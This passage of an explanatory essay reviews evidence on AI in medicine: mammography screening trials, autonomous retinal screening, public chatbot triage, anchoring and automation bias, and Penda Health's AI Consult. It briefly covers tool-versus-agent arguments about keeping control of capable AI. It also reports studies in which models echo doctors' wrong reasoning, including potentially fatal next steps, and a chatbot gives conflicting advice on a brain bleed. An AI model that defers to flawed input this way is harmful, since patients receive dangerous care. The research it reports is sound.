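2. Exams that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and exams that scored 10 went to two. The second could see what the first had concluded, as was already normal in the region.
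3. The radiologist saw the score from the start, but first read the images without any marks on them.
4. If the score was 8 or higher, she then turned on the marks. These highlighted suspicious calcium specks and soft-tissue lesions, each with its own score from 1 to 98.
5. She decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, and could first take a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

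If Transpara couldn't score an exam, which happened less than 1 per cent of the time, the exam went through ordinary double reading.

The software also flagged roughly the top 1 per cent of exams as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. So the radiologists weren't just approving the software's flags, even though their instructions favoured recall. Whether they were right not to recall so many depends on how many of those women later developed cancer.

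The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. Some of these cancers grew quickly after the scan, and others were already visible on it. The rate therefore shows some of what screening missed, which a count of detected cancers can't show. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results after two years of follow-up.

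| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent less reading, and the trial mainly tested whether this would cause more cancers to be missed. The researchers had agreed in advance to call the new method "non-inferior", meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the method narrowly met the criterion.

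The result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it doesn't establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group. It can rise because screening misses fewer cancers, or because it finds extra ones that wouldn't have appeared before the next round. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers.

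Most of the 76 were small invasive cancers, and finding those early could well help. Some might never have harmed the woman, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early form, which is the most likely to be harmless. As Sánchez notes, the trial wasn't designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI also shows how hard it can be to learn a tool's weak spots by using it. More cancers of most types were detected in the AI group, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be subtle on a mammogram. That difference could easily be chance. Even if it were real, none of the 16 radiologists could have noticed a shortfall of nine cancers spread among them over 20 months.

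### The radiologist who no longer reads the scan

In the AI group, Transpara's score extended the judgment of the radiologist who read the scan. She had the score and often some marks to help her, and she made the recall decision herself. But for about 92 scans in 100, the same score also replaced a second radiologist's judgment. It determined that one reading was enough, and nobody reviewed that decision for the individual woman.

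Lång and colleagues broke down the AI group's results by score for the first 80,000 women in the trial:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Exams | Cancers found | Exams read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One, without marks | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One, with marks | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two, with marks | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

It makes sense to send the second radiologist to the bottom row, where one exam in fourteen turns up a cancer. Reading the top row is close to the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people were bad at. A radiologist who read 5,000 of those exams a year would find about one cancer.

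Filing normal exams without a radiologist is also the obvious way to save more time, and Vara's software already does this. MASAI can't show whether it is safe, because a radiologist read all of those 30,464 exams. Without those readings, screening would have missed the six cancers, but some healthy women would have avoided a recall.

Other evidence supports keeping the radiologist less strongly than MASAI does. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared several ways of reading the same scans. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI found 4 per cent more cancers and AI alone found 2 per cent fewer, and both were non-inferior. MASAI had no AI-only group, so it shows that the new arrangement works but not how much the radiologists contributed to the result.

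The study also can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the rerouting. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists slower to recall women with low scores and quicker to recall women with high ones. The false-positive rate didn't rise, so they saw no sign of harmful automation bias, but they warned that overreliance could develop once radiologists came to see the system as safe.

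### A narrow tool that gives the result itself

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything, and a yearly eye exam can catch the damage in time to prevent most of the blindness it causes. More than half of patients miss that exam even in rich countries, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. IDx-DR lets ordinary clinics do the exam. A trained staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist.

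In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. The manufacturer, not the clinic's doctors, accepts liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

IDx-DR is narrow in almost every respect. *From validation to public health impact* points out that eye screening suits automation because it has structured images, standard disease thresholds and clear referral decisions. The *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. It had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent, and it could grade the photographs of 96.1 per cent of participants. It missed about 25 of the 198 people who had the disease. In routine use, nobody at the clinic would be reading the photographs to catch such misses.

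The features that make a narrow tool easy to measure also make its task easy to automate. If each case has a right answer and a regulator can count the errors, a clinic has less reason to pay a doctor to check every result.

IDx-DR replaces an eye specialist's judgment only when the patient would otherwise have seen one. A patient who would have skipped the exam gains a fairly accurate test, and no one's judgment is replaced. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye exam to 100 per cent. It also lists as a drawback that the system gets no continuing feedback once the clinician is out of the process.

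NaIA-RD, a Spanish tool, does much the same task as IDx-DR with much the same kind of image, but it proposes a result and a family doctor decides. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that in a before-and-after study of more than 42,000 patients, doctors using NaIA-RD caught more cases while keeping their specificity high. The difference between the tools is in how the clinic uses the software's answer, which in the US also depends on what regulators have authorised.

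### What goes wrong when the scope is open

A general chatbot accepts almost any question from anyone and can answer in almost any form. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the UK trial, covered by 404 Media, that tested how well this works for people who need medical advice. Each of the 1,298 participants received one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

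The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of cases. The participants included one in their final answer less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

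Roughly a quarter of the models' ability was lost before they gave an answer, and about half of the rest was lost afterwards. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39 per cent were relevant, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

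The chatbot also gave conflicting advice to two participants who sent similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues point out that this sensitivity to small changes makes it hard for users to form a mental model of the tool. If its failures depend on wording, a user can't learn which kinds of question not to ask it.

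An open chatbot leaves the user to frame the question entirely on their own. These participants didn't know which symptoms mattered, and a doctor would have asked about them. A tool that leaves the question to a radiologist can extend her judgment because she already knows what to ask. Someone without that knowledge may need a tool that does more of the framing.

The models in this trial date from 2024, and the participants were acting out an illness. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that doesn't help much if the user never mentions the stiff neck. Prompting the user for the missing facts might help more. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13,917 people who reported real symptoms through the Fitbit app. In one version of the Google chatbot, the user led the conversation. In four others, the user answered the chatbot's questions before getting a list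 of possible diagnoses, and these versions were on average about 28 per cent more accurate. But the study scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not what people decided to do about them, and the Oxford participants lost many of the right answers at that step.

A product can also restrict an LLM to helping someone prepare for a decision. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two structured assistants that helped them get ready for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe. Users of the structured assistants more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, though that doesn't show that their appointments went better. These assistants leave the diagnosis and the choice to the patient and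 her doctor.

Restricting a chatbot to one subject does much less to keep it from replacing the user's judgment. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, covers only health, but it advises people directly on how urgently to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that its mistakes can reach patients without a clinician in between.

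### Tools or agents

Some writers think AI developers should build bounded tools and avoid autonomous agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could develop as a large collection of services. Each would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and deliver a result. People could combine these services and use some of them to develop new ones, gaining very broad abilities without building one general agent with long-term goals of its own.

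The physicist Anthony Aguirre made a related case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence are the most dangerous, and he wants people to build powerful tools that don't combine all three.

Both arguments are mainly about keeping control of very capable AI, so they don't settle whether a particular tool leaves room for a person's judgment. IDx-DR is capable and autonomous but not general, and neither argument gives a strong reason to object to it. A clinic could also chain narrow tools together, with one scoring the scan, another filing the report and a third booking the next appointment. None of them would be a general agent, but a patient could go through the whole process without anyone judging her case.

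The best-known reply is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argues that organisations that let AI systems act on their own will outcompete those that don't, because a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and more expensive. Branwen also argues that agents will be better even at producing information, because they can choose what data to gather, what to calculate and what to try next, while a pure tool has to work with what it is given.

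Breast screening shows why the economic claim is plausible. When a radiologist reads about 5,000 low-scoring scans for each cancer she finds, a health service will be tempted to stop paying for those readings, especially if AI alone finds nearly as many cancers as two radiologists.

The evidence for the other claim is less clear. In the study by Breda and colleagues, chatbots that gathered more information gave better diagnoses than one that left this to the user, but there was no sign that letting them choose their own questions helped. The versions that chose their own were right 72 per cent of the time, and those that used standard medical questions 78 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. This was one short task, though, and the freedom to choose probably matters more in long tasks, where nobody can list the steps in advance.

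Even if Branwen is right on both claims, he is predicting what organisations will prefer, which may not be best for the people affected. Aguirre also takes the competitive pressure seriously, so he asks for legal limits on computing power and stricter liability instead of relying on companies to hold back.

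## Who judges first, and when the tool speaks

In the MASAI trial, radiologists saw Transpara's score before they read a mammogram but its marks only afterwards. Anyone who designs a tool to advise people has to decide when they see its output. The tool can show its answer before the person decides, or only after the person has given their own. It can also check the person's work in the background and alert them only if it finds a problem.

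The order matters because of anchoring. A radiologist who knows that the software marked a scan normal reads it differently than she would have without knowing. The usual advice is therefore to judge first. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane tells trainees to form their own reading before they open the AI's, and calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer. There is good evidence that anchoring happens, but much less that judging first leads to better decisions.

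### When the tool answers first

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The system was simulated, so the researchers controlled when it was wrong. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

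| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily drawn towards a rating that was too high.

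These percentages compare one set of mammograms with another, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 without a suggestion. Sánchez also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system. It was wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. It is hard to say which way that biases the result. Frequent errors might have made the radiologists suspicious, in which case a real tool with rare errors could mislead them more.

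Experienced readers may cope better with a false mark than with a missing one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans, with and without AI.<br>

In the aneurysm experiment, when the AI wrongly marked a healthy artery, inexperienced readers rated 23 per cent of the scans as unremarkable instead of 63 per cent. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable either way. An expert can look at a marked spot and dismiss it, but if the tool marks nothing, she has no particular spot to check.

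Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how readers perform when an AI tool fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Their eyes also settled on these images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

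The tool's false marks did no such damage. On healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the marks scored only 35 and 10 out of 100 and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them even though the marks were wrong.

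This was a pilot study with few readers, and its mammograms included far more AI misses than a screening clinic would see. Still, sensitivity dropped a lot, even though practice on the same images should have raised it. The researchers want manufacturers to set their tools to miss fewer cancers without showing more marks, because readers took 34 seconds on a case with four or more marks and 25 seconds on one with none. Those aims conflict unless the software itself improves, because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to mark more spots.

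### When the person answers first

The trial by Everett and colleagues compared the two orders. In one group, 27 doctors entered each written case into a customised version of GPT-4 and saw its diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, using ordinary references such as medical databases and Google. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise those answers after reading its analysis.

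Doctors scored an average of 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when they went first, compared with 75 per cent using ordinary references. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent. The 75 per cent comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who later saw the AI's analysis. The AI's median score was about 90 per cent, but its average is the fairer comparison because the other figures are also averages.

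The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 per cent better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient's care. That difference was statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16 per cent). This result goes against the usual advice, though it is one result from an exploratory trial with written cases.

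Anchoring may explain this, because leaning towards the first opinion helps when that opinion is usually the better one. Here the AI alone scored well above the doctors, so a doctor who leaned towards its answer would usually have done better.

The formula for joint accuracy shows when this stops being true. Suppose a doctor who sees the tool's answer first keeps 98 per cent of its right outputs and corrects 20 per cent of its wrong ones. If she answers first, she defends her own view more, so she keeps only 94 per cent of the right outputs but corrects 36 per cent of the wrong ones. With a tool that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, she gets 902 right answers if the tool goes first and 882 if she does. With a tool that is right in 700, she gets 746 if the tool goes first and 766 if she does. With these invented rates, the two orders give equal accuracy when the tool is right 80 per cent of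 the time. The real threshold depends on how strongly the order changes her behaviour, which someone would have to measure for each tool and group of users.

In 8 per cent of cases, a doctor's score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after she saw the AI's analysis, nearly always by just one point out of four. Everett and colleagues could detect these losses only because the doctors had already written down an answer. The AI may have misled doctors in the other group just as often, but nobody knows what they would have answered without it. A hospital might therefore ask doctors to answer first in a sample of cases, even if it normally shows them the tool's output at once.

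Answering first doesn't remove every bias, either. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations more when they matched their own judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their answers. Sometimes they changed only how confident they were, and the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. Some extra confidence is reasonable if the AI reached its answer independently, but not if it only repeated what the doctor had told it, because that gives her no new information.

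### When the second opinion copies the first

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI sometimes repeated the doctor's diagnoses, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently. When they later checked a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 3 per cent of cases when the AI answered first, but in 48 per cent when it had already seen the doctor's answers. So asking the doctor to go first can protect her from anchoring on the AI, but it can also bias the AI towards her diagnoses.

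In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm this does. They tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using 21 settings that differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model saw the case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, then with the reasoning of a doctor who had missed the correct diagnosis. No real doctors took part in these conversations.

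The wrong reasoning made the models less likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely, from a 29.8-point drop for GPT-4o to almost none for Gemini 3 Pro. The expert's reasoning raised accuracy by 20.4 points on average, but part of that gain probably came from copying the expert's list, which contained the right answer.

The models also repeated bad advice. The inexperienced doctor's reasoning included next steps that could harm the patient, and specialists had graded these steps by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of the steps that could lead to death, the most serious grade, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11 per cent.

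Lopez and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- **Ask the model first.** The doctor gets the model's list of diagnoses before she enters any reasoning of her own.
- **Tell the model about doubt.** The software adds a statement that the doctor isn't confident in her reasoning. For GPT-5, wrong reasoning had cut accuracy from 75.5 to 65.1 per cent, and this statement closed the gap without losing the benefit of an expert's reasoning.
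- **Run the model many times.** The software keeps only the next steps that appear in more than half of 20 runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32 to 5 per cent on average, but kept only 73 per cent of the helpful ones.
- **Let the model reason for longer.** With more reasoning, GPT-5 lost between 1.7 and 4.4 points to wrong reasoning instead of 10.4.

The last remedy has a drawback, which appeared when Lopez and colleagues had a simulated doctor argue with the models about their chosen diagnosis. With more reasoning, GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis against a wrong argument 94 per cent of the time, up from 54. But when its diagnosis was wrong and the doctor argued for the right one, it switched only 26 per cent of the time, down from 86. It had become more resistant to argument in general, which isn't the same as getting better at telling good arguments from bad. The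 statement of doubt also didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

Software can reconcile the first remedy with the advice that the doctor should judge first. The doctor writes down her answer, and the software gives the model only the facts of the case and keeps each answer hidden until both are finished. If the answers then agree, that is some evidence that they are right. The doctor still has to describe the case without slanting it towards her own diagnosis, and she has to work out a full answer every time.

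### Making people think before they see the answer

Asking for a person's answer before showing advice is a cognitive forcing function, a step built into a task to interrupt quick, habitual judgment and make the person think. The idea predates its use with AI. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists, and doctors may also take a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes.

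Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people recruited online. Each person looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested answers with reasons, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

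When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time. With the forcing designs, this fell to 48 per cent, and the share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent. People with no AI got 49 per cent of these meals right, so forcing undid less than half of the damage from wrong advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a simple delay.

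Forcing also barely changed overall accuracy. People identified the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. If they gained on the meals where the AI was wrong, they must have lost nearly as much on the meals where it was right. In the formula, *c* rose and *k* fell. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

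People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to like and trust a design less the better it protected them from the AI's errors. A company that chose its design by customer ratings could easily pick one that leaves users more exposed to wrong advice.

The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. Participants got better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, whether or not they enjoyed such thinking, but only those who enjoyed it clearly improved on the harder task of also choosing the best replacement.

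Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The designs did worst with people who disliked effortful thinking. In another experiment, people were less likely to rely on a wrong AI answer when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and even less likely when they saw the whole solution. Forcing can make people pause, but they also need the knowledge and motivation to use the pause.

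### A tool that stays silent unless it sees a problem

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool that leaves the clinician alone most of the time. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and usually work without a specialist nearby. While they type their notes, a program called AI Consult checks the notes for mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

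1. The clinician finishes typing in one of the main fields, such as symptoms, test orders, diagnosis or medicines, and moves to the next.
2. The software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, along with Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems.
3. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she can continue.
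5. She decides whether to change anything. If she does, the software checks the notes again.

In an example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis but overlooked a blood test that showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged the result, and the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says she thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert suggested that she check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

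The tool responds only after the clinician has written her own notes, so it can't anchor her first judgment. But its input includes her diagnosis, which may bias its response. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, wrong reasoning misled GPT-4o, the model AI Consult runs on, more than any other model tested. AI Consult is instructed to look for errors and not to offer its own diagnosis. This may make it less likely to agree with a wrong diagnosis, but nobody has measured whether it does. The tool is also limited to what the clinician types. If Njeri hadn't recorded the boy's heart rate, it would have had no basis for questioning her diagnosis.

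Penda had to learn when the tool should interrupt. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for advice, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. A clinician who doesn't suspect a mistake has little reason to ask. Penda then tried running the check as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained her plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Checking after each field catches a decision before she has told the patient.

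The threshold for red alerts mattered just as much. If alerts appear too often, clinicians stop reading them, which is known as alert fatigue. Penda kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, because a clinician can hardly choose tests without them. It relaxed the rule for incomplete medical histories, because following every such alert would have changed the clinicians' work too much. Penda also added a green tick to show that no alert was coming, because clinicians had kept waiting in case one was.

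### What AI Consult changed

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 patient visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to about half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without displaying them. Then 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking histories, 10 per cent fewer in ordering tests, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment than those without it. Eight days later, 3.8 per cent of their patients said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but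 such disagreement would tend to obscure a difference between the groups rather than create one.

The tool did little until Penda worked on how clinicians used it. In the first month, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in shadow mode, when clinicians saw no alerts. Having to acknowledge each pop-up didn't make them act on it. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and showed each clinician how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent, while it stayed near 40 per cent in the other group.

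Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, with no such fall in shadow mode. Clinicians may have learned to practise better medicine, or partly to write notes that don't trigger alerts.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the later randomised trial that Ranji cited as evidence that better task scores don't guarantee better health. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

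Treatment failed slightly more often for patients whose clinicians had AI Consult (2.2 per cent) than for other patients (2.0 per cent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval is wide enough that the adjusted result is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a small harm.

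Raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. Imagine a tool that cuts failures by a fifth at each of two clinics, one of which treats much sicker patients:

| | Patients | Treatment failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier clinic, without the tool | 3,000 | 30 | 1.0% |
| Healthier clinic, with the tool | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
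| Sicker clinic, without the tool | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Sicker clinic, with the tool | 3,000 | 96 | 3.2% |
| Both clinics, without the tool | 4,000 | 70 | 1.75% |
| Both clinics, with the tool | 4,000 | 104 | 2.6% |

The tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful in the totals, because most patients treated with it came from the clinic with sicker patients. The adjusted analysis avoids this error by comparing patients within the same clinic.

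Something similar probably happened in Kenya. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians, not patients, and patient numbers were very uneven. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At another, the figures were 90 and 585. The adjusted result is the better guide, but it depends on only 196 treatment failures and a statistical model of how clinics and clinicians differ.

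The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 per cent to 1, but not a smaller benefit. One of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. So the trial shows only that AI Consult is unlikely to make a large difference to patients, and it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

The effect on clinicians' work was clearer. Kenyan family doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70 per cent higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

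### When clinicians ignore good alerts

The same doctors reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 cases.

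Clinicians followed the advice fully just 195 times, so at least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved following it only partly or not at all. Underreliance was therefore the main problem with these alerts. Dratsch and colleagues found overreliance instead when radiologists saw a suggested rating beside every scan. This may be partly because following an alert means a busy clinician has to go back and change something she has already decided, whereas accepting a suggested rating saves her work.

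Some of the clinicians may have had reasons the reviewers couldn't see. For example, a patient might have refused a test, or the clinician might have examined something without writing it down. Njeri told NPR that she finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong. A clinician who gets many correct but unhelpful alerts could reasonably start to skim them and then miss an important one.

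A green tick creates the opposite risk, because the clinician may take it as approval. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns of "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially when it is highly reliable. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the doctors on the rating panel found treatment errors in 34 per cent of visits where AI Consult's last response on treatment was green, and diagnostic errors in 21 per cent of those where its last response on the diagnosis was green. After a red response, the rates were 68 and 46 per cent respectively, so the colours did carry information, but a green tick was far from proof that the clinician was right.

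Researchers could use Penda's shadow mode to test whether the green tick makes clinicians less careful. They could take visits where the software's first response was green and compare later errors between clinicians who saw the tick and clinicians who didn't.

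## Helping a clinician notice that the tool is wrong

A clinician can correct only the mistakes she notices, and some are much easier to notice than others. Suppose an LLM drafts reports on abdominal scans. If a draft describes a female patient's prostate, the radiologist will spot the mistake as she reads. If it gives a 14-millimetre growth on the kidney as 4 millimetres, nothing in the sentence looks wrong, and she will find the mistake only by checking the scan.

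Software that writes fluently makes plausible mistakes like this more common. An LLM generates text by predicting likely next words from patterns in human writing, so its false statements usually have the same grammar, vocabulary and detail as its true ones. Simpler software is more likely to fail visibly, for example by leaving a field blank or printing an impossible number.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked an LLM for "plausible but incorrect" summaries of news articles about conservation, to use as wrong answers in an experiment. One article reported that feeding predators had reduced attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53 to 22 per cent. The LLM's false summary reported a 35 per cent rise in breeding success and a 70 per cent drop in predator sightings. A reader who hasn't seen the article can't tell from the wording which version is true.

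### Trained doctors and flawed advice

Knowing that LLMs make plausible mistakes doesn't reliably protect doctors from them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

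Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the unaltered ones scored 84.9 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per altered case.

The gap between the two groups reflects both the harm from the errors and the benefit of good advice, since the comparison group had good advice on all six cases. A third group working without AI would have separated these effects. Every doctor in the trial had also taken the course, so it may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

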